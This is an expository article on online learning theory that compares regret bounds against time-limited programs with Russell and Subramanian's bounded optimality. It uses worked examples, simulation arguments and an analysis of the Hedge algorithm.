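# Regret bounds against polynomial-time policies as a stand-in for bounded optimality

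## Regret, efficient policies and bounded optimality

Regret is how much less a learner earned than the best of a stated set of competitors over the same rounds. The learner is a program that makes a long series of decisions and improves with experience. The competitors are policies, which are rules that map the history of observations and actions to the next action or prediction. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on regret. If the competitors include every policy that a computer can run within a stated time, the bound makes precise the idea of doing about as well as a limited machine can.

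Bounded optimality is an older and stricter way to make that idea precise. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program on the same machine does better in the given environments. The concept grew out of a criticism of economics. As Orton recounts in *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives* (2023), the political scientist Herbert Simon objected in 1957 to models that treated people as perfectly rational, since people can process only so much information. Computer programs are limited in the same way. The best strategy for chess has a short mathematical definition, but a program would have to evaluate at least 10^120 board states to carry it out.

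### Environments, programs and value

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, built their definition from a few simple parts. An environment *E* is a set of states with a starting state and two functions. One function gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and the other gives what the agent observes in each state. A policy maps the observations so far to the next action. (Russell and Subramanian call it an agent function. They leave past actions out of its input, which loses nothing, because the past actions of a deterministic policy follow from its past observations.)

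A policy is a mathematical function, and something has to compute it. At each time step, a machine *M* running an agent program *l* updates the program's internal state and outputs an action, which may be to do nothing while the program is still working. A program running on a machine therefore produces a policy, but many policies have no program that produces them on a given machine. For example, a chess program that searches every line to the end would find the best move in each position, but it would lose on time. The policy of always playing the best move before the clock runs out is a well-defined function, but no program on an ordinary computer produces it.

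The last part is value. A utility function assigns a number to each possible history of states, and the value *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the utility of the history that results when program *l* runs on machine *M* in environment *E*. If the designer does not know which environment the agent will meet, but has probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for the members *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on of a set **E**, the value is the average weighted by those probabilities:

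$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = p_1 V(l, M, E_1) + p_2 V(l, M, E_2) + \cdots$$

### Bounded optimality and its asymptotic version

A perfectly rational agent follows the policy with the highest value among all policies, whether or not any machine can compute it. Russell and Subramanian restrict the maximum to the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs that the machine can run. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

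$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

A bounded-optimal agent runs a program that does best on average in the given environments, out of all the programs that fit on its machine. Such a program always exists because only finitely many programs fit. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess.

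The best program can differ from the most accurate one. Suppose a machine has three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline falls at random between 0 and 10 seconds, and the machine then acts on the best answer it has finished. The slowest procedure, run alone, finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The middle one finishes in time with probability 0.5, so its expected value is 0.25. No sequence of the three does better than 0.25.

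The strict definition depends on every detail of the machine. Computer scientists avoid the same problem when they compare algorithms: they treat a sorting method that takes time proportional to *n* log *n* as better than one that takes *n*², and ignore constant factors. Russell and Subramanian carried this habit over. Let *n* measure the complexity of an environment, let *V*\*(*l*, *M*, *n*, **E**) be the lowest value that program *l* obtains in any environment of complexity *n*, and let *kM* be the machine *M* made *k* times faster. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal, in the worst-case sense, if

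$$\exists k, n_0 \;\; \forall l', n: \quad n > n_0 \Rightarrow V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

There must be a single constant *k*, the same for every rival, such that on all large enough problems, *l* on a machine *k* times faster does at least as well as any rival on the original machine. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because the environment keeps changing while the program computes. An average-case version drops *n* and compares expected values.

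Russell and Subramanian build a program from the three procedures above without using the distribution of the deadline. It runs the fastest procedure twice and then the slowest. On a machine four times as fast, it reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, a bounded-optimal program reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7. The general-purpose program is ahead from its first answer on, but it needs the faster machine. The practical value of the asymptotic property depends on *k*, and Russell and Subramanian would be happy with it unless *k* were enormous.

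One can compute the best program for machines this simple, but Russell and Subramanian thought strict bounded optimality a difficult goal for richer ones. There are too many candidate programs to try them all, and proving that one is best means proving that no other program does better, which is the kind of statement complexity theorists find hardest to prove. Orton gives the example of a game whose goal is to factor large integers. A general theory that identified the best program for every game would have to identify the best factoring program, and when Orton wrote, decades of research had not settled whether a fast one exists. P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, is an obstacle to such a theory for the same reason.

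### Computing regret

Regret avoids the need to identify the best program, because it only compares totals. Let a learner *A* act for *T* rounds, let Π be the comparison class (the set of policies against which the learner's total counts), and let *r*ₜ(π) be what policy π would have earned in round *t*. Then

$$\text{Regret}_T(A) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(A)$$

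Many authors count losses instead of rewards and define regret as the learner's total loss minus the smallest total loss in the class, which is equivalent. Suppose the learner must guess a bit in each of four rounds and earns 1 for each right guess. The outcomes are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the learner guesses 0, 1, 1, 1.

| Policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
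| Always guess 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Always guess 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat the last outcome (first guess 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The learner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The best policy in the class earned 3 and the learner earned 2, so the regret is 1, or 0.25 per round. The benchmark is a single policy followed in every round. Switching to the right policy each round would have earned 4, but regret does not measure the learner against that. A learner that happened to guess 1, 1, 0, 1 would have had a regret of −1. A learner can also have no regret and still perform badly if every policy in the class performs badly.

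If regret grows sublinearly with *T*, meaning that regret divided by *T* tends to zero, then in the long run the learner does as well on average as the best fixed strategy in hindsight (Hazan, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, 2019). Total regret can still keep growing. For example, if regret is at most √*T*, it is at most 10 over 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and at most 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

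A learner that always follows the policy with the best record so far can have regret that grows linearly. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an example with two policies, always guess 0 and always guess 1, in which the learner guesses 0 when their records are tied. If the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the learner is wrong every time, while either constant guess is wrong about half the time. Its regret after *T* rounds is at least *T*/2, so its average regret never falls below 1/2. For any finite class of *N* predictors and bounded losses, a learner that chooses at random with suitable probabilities can do better, keeping its expected regret below a constant times √(*T* log *N*) on every sequence of outcomes.

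### Worst-case and Bayesian regret

A guarantee that holds for every sequence of losses is a bound on worst-case regret. Hazan includes the worst case in the definition of regret, taking the largest value over all loss sequences an adversary might choose. When the learner faces one unknown environment, the worst case is the environment in which its regret is largest.

Bayesian regret is an average instead. It starts from a prior φ, a probability distribution over environments that expresses what the designer believes before any data arrive. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, write it as

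$$\text{BayesRegret}(T, A, \varphi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Regret}(T, A, M^*) \mid M^* \sim \varphi\right]$$

where *M*\* is now the true environment, drawn from the prior. Imagine two environments, with prior probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, in which the learner's regret is 10 and 1,000. Its Bayesian regret is 9.9 + 10 = 19.9, and its worst-case regret is 1,000. This is the weakness that *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out: a bound that holds on average over the prior leaves room for hard individual environments in which the learner does poorly.

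The average carries some information about individual cases. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, apply Markov's inequality, which implies that a non-negative quantity has at most a one in ten chance of reaching ten times its mean. In the example, regret reaches 199 with probability at most 0.1. The inequality applies in their setting because the benchmark is the best available action in every round, so regret cannot be negative. Against a limited comparison class, regret can be negative, as the four-round table showed.

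Russo and Van Roy also bound the Bayesian regret of a learner with a wrong prior. If the true probability of each environment is at most *c* times the probability the learner assumed, its Bayesian regret is at most *c* times its Bayesian regret under the assumed prior. If the assumed prior gave zero probability to an environment that can occur, no such *c* exists and the bound gives no guarantee. The choice between the two kinds of regret therefore depends on how much one trusts the prior. The two are equal when the learner's regret is the same in every environment, and differ most when its regret is very large in a rare environment.

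### Realizable and agnostic learning

A regret bound is only as strong as its comparison class. Learning is realizable if the class contains the truth, or the optimal policy, and in that case a learner with low regret performs nearly as well as possible. For predictions scored by squared error, Foster and Rakhlin show that in the realizable case the learner's expected regret is an upper bound on the expected total squared distance between its predictions and the true average outcomes, so a learner with small regret also predicts those averages accurately.

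Agnostic learning doesn't assume that any member of the class fits the data perfectly. The learner has to do nearly as well as the best member, however bad that member is. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) illustrates this with small decision trees, which sort cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions. Even if no small tree classifies the data perfectly, a learner can still come close to the best one.

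Russell and Subramanian used an agnostic guarantee to reach bounded optimality by learning. Their learner finds one decision procedure for each possible running time, with quality within ε of the best procedure of that running time, and estimates the quality of each to within ε_q. It then puts the procedures in the order that is best according to those estimates. With high probability, the resulting program's value is at most ε + 2ε_q below that of the bounded-optimal program. The result covers only their simple machines, and the learning takes place outside the agent, before it goes to work. The result bounds the program's shortfall from the best program instead of claiming that the two are equal, and a regret bound does the same for an agent that learns while it works.

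### Polynomial time and the substitute

A policy counts as efficient here if it runs in polynomial time. The running time of an algorithm on inputs of size *n* is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of that size. It is polynomial if, for large enough *n*, it is at most a constant times *n*ᶜ for some fixed *c*. At *n* = 100, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10^30. A policy's input is the history so far, so a polynomial-time policy computes its next action in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of that history. Since *n*^100 is also polynomial, a usable guarantee has to set a specific limit on running time.

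*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that limited computation also limits how much information an agent can hold. When that limit binds, the agent's regret typically persists instead of vanishing as it learns. Vanishing average regret against a benchmark with unlimited computation may therefore be impossible for any real machine, which is a good reason to limit the competitors to polynomial-time policies.

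In place of a boundedly optimal agent, this approach uses a learner that gets nearly as much reward as any policy computable within a stated time limit, in the sense that its regret against those policies is sublinear. The learner itself may need more computing time than the policies it is compared with. Nobody has to know which of those policies is best, since the bound covers all of them.

In her 2018 learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy seeks guarantees of AI alignment, meaning that AI systems pursue the goals people intend, in the form of regret bounds. She reasons that a guarantee of high reward is to some extent a guarantee of alignment if the reward reflects what people want. In an update, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) puts limits on computation first among the problems a theory of intelligent agents must solve. She adds that a realistic agent can rarely assume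 that its true environment is among the hypotheses it considers, and that the theory of learning without that assumption is much less developed for agents that act than for programs that only predict.

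## Choosing the comparison policies and the learner's computing budget

The meaning of a guarantee that a learner will earn nearly as much as any efficient policy depends on how long the comparison policies may run, how long their programs may be, whether one program must handle inputs of every size, and which environments the bound covers. These choices also determine how much computing time the learner needs.

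### The time limit

A bound with a fixed exponent might cover all programs that choose their action in round *t* within about *t*² steps. Such a program has time to compare every pair of past observations, but not every triple. A learner could meet this bound and still do much worse than a simple program that looks for patterns in triples. A bound for all polynomials covers programs that compare observations in groups of any fixed size.

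The broader bound gives up something in return, because no single number of rounds is enough for the learner to catch up with every competitor. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, constructs a learner that predicts bits and works through a numbered list of competitors. After *N* rounds, its expected number of mistakes exceeds that of competitor *e* by at most

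$$2^e + C\sqrt{N}\,(1 + \log(e+2))$$

for some constant *C*. The term 2ᵉ appears because the learner ignores competitor *e* for the first 2ᵉ − 1 rounds. Average regret against any one competitor tends to zero, but the bound allows about a billion extra mistakes against competitor number 30 before that competitor even enters the calculation.

Leshem proves this for a class of programs much larger than the polynomial-time class and notes that the construction also works for polynomial-time programs with explicit clocks. A clock stops a program when its time is up, so the learner can list its competitors without working out which programs are fast enough.

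### Why the learner needs more time than its competitors

A learner cannot have low regret on every sequence against programs that run slightly longer than it does. The proof is a simulation argument. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's program of inductive logic, to show that no computable method can detect every computable pattern (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff induction*).

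Take a deterministic learner *L* that predicts one bit per round and uses at most *g*(*t*) steps in round *t*. In each round, the environment runs a copy of *L* on the history so far and outputs the opposite of what *L* predicts. *L* is therefore wrong in all *T* rounds. Now consider a competitor that also runs a copy of *L* on the history and predicts the opposite bit. It is right in every round, so the regret of *L* is *T*. The competitor needs *g*(*t*) steps plus the few that it takes to flip a bit. Its program is also only slightly longer than that of *L*, by a constant number of bits, as Legg (2018) shows in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*

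For example, when this environment simulates a learner that follows the policy with the best record so far, it produces the alternating sequence that defeats that learner.

Randomization can halve the learner's regret in this environment but cannot make it sublinear. Suppose *L* outputs a probability *q* of guessing 1 and tosses a coin with that bias. The environment can compute *q* but not the result of the toss, so it outputs 0 if *q* is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. *L* is then wrong with probability at least 1/2 in every round. Its expected number of mistakes is at least *T*/2, while a competitor that repeats the environment's calculation makes none. A learner that tosses a fair coin achieves this bound, because it makes *T*/2 mistakes on average on every sequence.

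The argument still works if the environment has only an estimate of *q*. Leshem uses one that is off by less than 1/6. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the environment outputs 0, and the learner guesses 1 with probability more than 1/3. The other case is similar, so the learner's expected loss over *T* rounds is at least *T*/3.

If the learner reveals only its guesses, the environment can estimate *q* by running the learner many times with fresh random bits. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate from *m* runs is off by more than 1/6 with probability at most 2e^(−*m*/18). With 350 runs per round, the chance of one or more such errors in a million rounds is below 1%. The competitor has to use the same random bits as the environment to get the same estimate. Both could generate these bits with a pseudorandom function, which turns a short key into bits that look random to any efficient program.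 This competitor is about 350 times slower than the learner, and the factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Legg also concludes that a predictor must contain about *n* bits of information if it eventually learns to predict every sequence that programs of up to *n* bits can generate. Legg's own predictor of this kind stores the number of such programs that keep producing output forever, because it cannot compute that number. If every competitor has a time limit, the learner does not need that number. A short program can then run all the competitors, but doing so takes a long time.

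### How much more time is enough

The gap in computing budget between the learner and its competitors can be very small. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) study an agent that repeatedly chooses an option and estimates the reward it will receive. Its competitors, called hypotheses, each recommend an option and promise a reward. In the long run, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must also have followed its recommendations often enough to show that the hypothesis overpromises.

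This requirement differs from low regret, but it leads to the same kind of computing budget. Let *O*(*g*(*t*)) mean at most a constant times *g*(*t*), and let the hypotheses be all those that run in time *O*(*g*(*t*)). An agent can meet the requirement in time *O*(*g*(*t*)*q*(*t*)), where *q* grows to infinity as slowly as one likes. The factor *q*(*t*) covers the time needed for a growing number of hypotheses whose constants in the time bound also grow.

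Time *O*(*g*(*t*)) is too little. If the agent were that fast, some hypothesis in the class could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it could never show that the promise was false. (This assumes that the agent keeps facing choices in which its own estimate is below 1.)

The same pattern holds for low regret in prediction and extends to larger classes. The table includes primitive-recursive programs, the class in Leshem's theorem. These programs set a limit on each loop's repetitions before the loop starts, so they always halt.

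| Competitors | Time the learner needs |
|---|---|
| All programs that run in time *O*(*g*(*t*)) | More than *O*(*g*(*t*)), but *O*(*g*(*t*)*q*(*t*)) is enough for any *q* that grows to infinity, however slowly |
| All polynomial-time programs | More than any polynomial, but *t*^*q*(*t*) is enough |
| All primitive-recursive programs | More than any primitive-recursive program, but a computable learner exists |
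| All programs that always halt | No computable learner exists |

A small budget can increase the regret against each competitor, because the slower *q* grows, the later the learner starts considering that competitor. A learner that uses barely more computing time than its competitors may therefore take extremely long to match their performance.

### Program length

A class with no limit on program length is too large for a useful bound, even if every program in it is fast. For any sequence of *T* outcomes, some fast program stores those outcomes and looks them up. The best competitor in hindsight therefore never makes a mistake, and the learner's regret equals its number of mistakes. If the outcomes are fair coin tosses, any learner's regret is *T*/2 on average.

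One solution is to cap the length of the programs. The regret bound for finite classes is a constant times √(*T* log *N*). There are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs of at most ℓ bits, so the regret is at most a constant times √(*T*ℓ). For programs of up to 1,000 bits and a million rounds, √(*T* log *N*) is about 26,000 mistakes, or 2.6% of the rounds.

The other solution is to let the bound grow with the length of the competitor. Sterkenburg gives a short proof of such a bound for logarithmic loss, in which a predictor that gave the actual outcome probability *p* loses −log *p*. Give each predictor *i* a positive weight *w*(*i*) such that the weights add up to at most 1. Let μᵢ(*x*) be the probability that predictor *i* assigns to the whole sequence *x*. The learner assigns *x* the weighted sum

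$$\xi(x) = \sum_j w(j)\,\mu_j(x) \;\ge\; w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$$

Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

$$-\log \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log \mu_i(x) + \log\frac{1}{w(i)}$$

The left side is the learner's total loss and −log μᵢ(*x*) is that of predictor *i*, so the regret is at most log(1/*w*(*i*)), however long the sequence is. If a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), the regret against it is at most ℓ bits. (The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.)

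The learner loses at most 100 bits more in total than a 100-bit program does. For a program with a million random outcomes written into it, the bound is about a million bits. The learner would lose the same amount by giving every outcome a probability of 1/2, so the bound is uninformative. The length penalty therefore makes a separate rule against memorized outcomes unnecessary. Program length depends on the programming language, but switching to another general-purpose language adds at most a constant, the length of an interpreter.

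### One program for all sizes or a new circuit for each

Each program in a uniform class works for inputs of every size. A nonuniform class allows a different circuit for each size, even if nobody has a method for constructing them. Equivalently, its programs receive advice, a string that depends only on the size of the input. A bound against a nonuniform class covers more competitors. For example, the circuit for 1,000-bit inputs might contain the factors of a particular large number, which no known program could find in reasonable time.

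In online learning, the size must be a quantity that stays fixed during the *T* rounds, such as the number of bits in each observation, so that each competitor uses one circuit throughout. If the size were the length of the history, it would change every round, and one bit of advice per round could encode the next outcome. The class would then contain a perfect predictor for every sequence.

The circuits must also be small compared with the number of rounds, *T*. There are at most 2^(*O*(*s* log *s*)) circuits with *s* gates, so the bound for finite classes limits regret to at most a constant times √(*T s* log *s*). If *s* is about √*T*, this is roughly *T*^(3/4), which is sublinear. If *s* is larger than *T*, the bound gives no information, and a circuit may have room to store all the outcomes.

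Advice makes it much easier to prove that an optimal algorithm exists, but it also makes the result much less useful. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, considers questions that have a definite answer but take too long to settle. For example, someone without time to test whether 7,614,829 is prime can still check that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and estimate the probability that it is prime at about 22%. Kosoy calls an estimator optimal if no polynomial-time competitor has a smaller average squared error, except by an amount that becomes negligible in a specified sense.

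Every problem has an optimal estimator if the estimator can use advice whose length grows logarithmically with the input size. The proof simply uses the best short program for each input size as the advice for that size. This does not help anyone build the estimator, because there may be no way to find that program.

Kosoy also proves that a uniform estimator exists when a uniform, efficient sampler can generate random questions with estimates of their answers that are right on average. The estimator generates many such questions, tries every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the program with the smallest error. The learner needs data instead of advice, which is much closer to what a regret bound offers.

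The simulation argument still applies to a learner with advice. If the learner is a circuit, a slightly larger circuit can contain a copy of it and flip its output.

### Arbitrary and restricted environments

A bound for arbitrary environments must hold even for the sequence that the simulation argument constructs, so restricting the environments can make the guarantee much stronger. Leshem gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias *p*. In the long run, no computable predictor can have an error rate below the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, and a program that predicts whichever outcome has been more common so far achieves that rate.

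Leshem extends this to all computable sources that are stationary (their statistics do not change over time) and ergodic (one long sequence is enough to reveal those statistics). A primitive-recursive program achieves the lowest possible error rate on every typical sequence from such a source. Leshem's learner has low regret against that program, so it achieves the same rate. No computable program does better in the long run, even one much slower than the learner. The simulation argument does not contradict this, because the sequence it constructs is not typical of any such source.

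Sterkenburg separates two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The first is that the environment is computable, and the goal is then a method that succeeds in every computable environment. The second is only that the competing methods are computable, and the goal is then a method that does as well as any of them. The second assumption is easier to defend, since people can only use methods they can compute, while the environment may not be computable.

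Kosoy's case for relative guarantees is similar but concerns computing time. A learner has to calculate what each of its hypotheses about the world predicts and how to act if it is true, so the hypotheses must be simpler to compute than the learner. The world is more complex than the learner, since it contains the learner and may contain other agents like it. If Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulation, neither simulation ever finishes. The true environment is therefore too complex to be among the hypotheses, and a guarantee that assumes it is among them does not apply. A guarantee relative to a set of policies doesn't need that assumption.

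Kosoy also shows how to write such a guarantee as a kind of hypothesis. An ordinary hypothesis is a single environment. A "fuzzy model" φ gives every environment μ a degree of membership between 0 and 1, with at least one environment at 1. If utilities also lie between 0 and 1, the score of a policy π on the model is

$$\min_{\mu}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U] + 1 - \phi(\mu)\right)$$

where the expectation is the average utility of π in environment μ. A low degree of membership raises an environment's term, so environments with low membership have less influence on the minimum.

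Now choose a policy π₀ and let the membership of each environment be the expected utility that π₀ obtains there. The score becomes

$$1 - \max_{\mu}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi_0}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]\right)$$

This score is 1 minus the largest amount by which π falls short of π₀ in any environment. Suppose there are three environments, in which π₀ obtains 1, 0.9 and 0.3 and π obtains 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The three terms in the minimum are 1, 0.9 and 1.2, so the score is 0.9 and the largest shortfall is 0.1. A score of 1 means π does at least as well as π₀ in every environment.

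If each efficient policy has its own fuzzy model and a learner's score tends to 1 on every model, the learner's shortfall against each efficient policy tends to 0. This encoding defines the goal but does not guarantee that a learner can reach it. For example, if the first action irreversibly determines the outcome and the learner has no clue which action is right, it cannot match both a policy that takes one action and a policy that takes the other.

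### Comparison with asymptotic bounded optimality

Both low regret and asymptotic bounded optimality give the agent more computing power than its rivals. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the agent's machine is *k* times faster, for some constant *k*. The simulation argument does not rule this out, because a rival on the slower machine may not be able to simulate the agent in time.

A constant-factor advantage in computing time is not enough against the class *O*(*g*(*t*)). For any *k*, the class contains programs that take *k* times as long as *g*(*t*), so the learner's advantage has to grow without limit. A constant is enough if the class has a cap on program length and an exact time limit, but for a learner that runs every competitor, the constant is about the number of competitors. For programs of up to 100 bits, that is about 2.5 × 10^30.

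A regret bound of *R*(*T*) also allows the learner to earn up to *R*(*T*) less than the best competitor, whereas asymptotic bounded optimality allows no shortfall in sufficiently complex environments. The bound does not restrict when the losses occur, so a learner with a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds may have failed in 1,000 consecutive rounds.

The two concepts also handle delay differently. Russell and Subramanian include any loss from acting late in a program's value, as when the chess program loses on time. In the usual regret model, the next round doesn't start until the learner answers, so extra computation carries no penalty. If each decision has a deadline of one second and the learner takes ten, a regret bound proved in that model does not apply.

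Oesterheld and colleagues make a related comparison between their theory and bounded optimality. They can construct agents that meet their requirement for very general classes of hypotheses, whereas boundedly optimal agents are hard to design in general. But the agents they construct behave reasonably only in the limit. An agent with no efficient way to predict distant binary digits of π can learn to treat them as fair coin tosses, but it need not do so at first.

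### When low regret implies near-optimal value

Low regret implies near-optimal value within the comparison class if the regret bound compares what the policies would really have earned. Let *V*ₜ(π, *E*) be the expected total reward of policy π when it acts from the start in environment *E* for *T* rounds. Suppose that in every environment, the learner *A* earns at most *R*(*T*) less than the best policy in the class Π. Averaging over the prior gives

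$$\mathbb{E}_E[V_T(A,E)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_E\left[\max_{\pi\in\Pi} V_T(\pi,E)\right] - R(T) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_E[V_T(\pi,E)] - R(T)$$

The last maximum is the value of the bounded-optimal policy, the single policy in the class that does best on average over the prior. The learner's average reward per round is therefore at most *R*(*T*)/*T* below that policy's. A bound on Bayesian regret is enough for this, because it bounds the average over the prior directly. The middle expression allows a different policy in each environment, so the learner can also do better than the bounded-optimal policy.

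The converse is false, because a bounded-optimal program can have high regret in an unlikely environment. Suppose environment A has probability 0.99 and B has probability 0.01. A hard-coded program earns 1 per round in A and nothing in B. A learner earns nothing for 30 rounds while it identifies the environment, and then earns 1 per round in either one. Over *T* rounds, the hard-coded program earns 0.99*T* on average, and the learner earns *T* − 30 if *T* is at least 30.

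| Rounds | Hard-coded program | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 970 |
| 3,000 | 2,970 | 2,970 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,970 |

If only these two programs fit on the machine, the hard-coded one is bounded-optimal for runs shorter than 3,000 rounds and the learner is bounded-optimal for longer runs. The learner's regret is 30 in either environment and the hard-coded program's regret in B is *T*, measured against two policies that earn 1 per round, one suited to A and one to B. The 3,000-round threshold is 30 divided by the probability of B. If that probability were one in a million, the hard-coded program would be better for runs shorter than 30 million rounds.

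A designer who trusts the prior and knows the agent will act for only 1,000 rounds should therefore prefer the hard-coded program, despite its linear regret in B. Designers have a reason to prefer the learner if they doubt the probability of 0.01 or cannot accept failure in B.

The inequality above can also fail to apply when the environment responds to the learner's choices. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the rewards depend on the probability *p* that the agent will choose option 1. Option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 + *p*/2, and option 2 gives *p*/4 more than that. An agent that always chooses option 1 gets 3/4, but its regret is 1/4 because option 2 would have given 1. If the agent always chooses option 2, both options give 1/4, so it has zero regret despite the lower reward.

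The agent with no regret earns a third as much as the other agent. The regret calculation uses the payoff each alternative action would have had in the situation that the agent's own policy created. Policy regret instead compares the agent's earnings with what a competitor would have earned if the environment had responded to that competitor from the start.

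## Building a learner by running every short program

A learner can get low regret against a set of programs by running all of them, tracking their losses, and giving more weight to those with lower total loss. The standard algorithm for this is Hedge, also known as exponential weights. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) credits Hedge's regret bound to Vovk in 1990, Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994, and Freund and Schapire in 1997.

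### The Hedge algorithm

The designer chooses a maximum program length, a time limit per round, and a positive number η, the learning rate. Let *N* be the number of programs within the length limit. Each program starts with a weight of 1. In every round, the learner does the following:

1. It runs each program on the history until the time limit. If a program has not produced a valid prediction by then, its prediction is 0.
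2. It picks one program at random, with probability proportional to the program's weight, and makes the same prediction.
3. It observes the outcome and calculates the loss of every program, a number between 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies each program's weight by *e* to the power of −η times that program's loss.

Because of the default prediction, a string of bits that is not a valid program does no harm, and neither does a program that runs forever.

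The three policies from the earlier four-round example show how the weights change. Let η = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so each mistake halves a policy's weight.

| Round | Outcome | Weight of "always 1" | Weight of "always 0" | Weight of "repeat the last outcome" | Learner's chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 8/9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

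The learner makes 2.02 mistakes on average. The best policy makes one, so the learner's expected regret is 1.02.

### The regret bound

The proof follows the total weight of all the programs, which shrinks whenever the learner is likely to make a mistake. Let *W*ₜ be the total weight before round *t*, let *p*ₜ(*i*) be the probability that the learner picks program *i*, and let *c*ₜ(*i*) be that program's loss. The learner's expected loss *c*ₜ is the average of the programs' losses, weighted by these probabilities. In each round,

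$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta c_t(i)} \;\le\; e^{-\eta c_t + \eta^2/8}$$

The inequality is a form of Hoeffding's inequality for losses between 0 and 1, which *A consistent deterministic regression tree for non-parametric prediction of time series* (2014) uses in the same way. Let *C* be the learner's total expected loss over *T* rounds and *C*(*i*) the total loss of program *i*. The total weight starts at *N*, so multiplying the inequalities for all the rounds gives an upper limit on the final total weight:

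$$W_{T+1} \le N e^{-\eta C + \eta^2 T/8}$$

The final total weight is also at least the final weight of any single program, which is *e* to the power of −η*C*(*i*). *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) makes the same comparison in its analysis of Hedge. Putting the two limits together and taking logarithms gives

$$C - C(i) \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

A high learning rate makes the first term small, because the learner quickly moves its weight to the programs with good records. It makes the second term large, because the learner also reacts strongly to a few unlucky rounds. The best choice is η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), which makes the terms equal and gives

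$$\text{Regret}_T \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound of √(2*T* ln *N*), which is twice as large.

For *T* = 100,000 rounds, the bound allows the following numbers of extra mistakes:

| Maximum program length | Number of programs | Regret at most | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2.1 million | 853 | 0.9% |
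| 100 bits | 2.5 × 10^30 | 1,871 | 1.9% |

Moving from 20-bit to 100-bit programs only about doubles the regret bound, which depends on the square root of the logarithm of *N*, but computing time grows in proportion to *N*. With 20-bit programs and a million steps for each program in each round, a machine that performs a trillion steps per second would finish all 100,000 rounds in about two and a half days. With 100-bit programs, a machine a million times faster would need about 80,000 years to run a single step of each program.

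A hundred bits is also very short for a program, about 12 typed characters. For programs of up to 10,000 bits, the bound is about 18,600 mistakes, still well below the 50,000 that a learner would make by tossing a coin. A hundred thousand rounds therefore provide enough data to compete with programs of a useful length, but no computer could run all of those programs.

### Giving shorter programs more weight

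The learner can do better against short programs if they start with more weight. Suppose a program of *L* bits starts with weight 2^(−*L*), as in the earlier bound for logarithmic loss. In the proof, ln *N* becomes the logarithm of 1 divided by the program's starting weight, which is *L* ln 2. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (2018) uses a more general version of this term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the starting weights are from the weights of the competitor. The regret bound against a program of *L* bits is then

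$$\frac{L \ln 2}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

With the best η for that length, this is √(*TL* ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59√(*TL*). Over 100,000 rounds, that is 833 for a 20-bit program and 1,862 for a 100-bit program.

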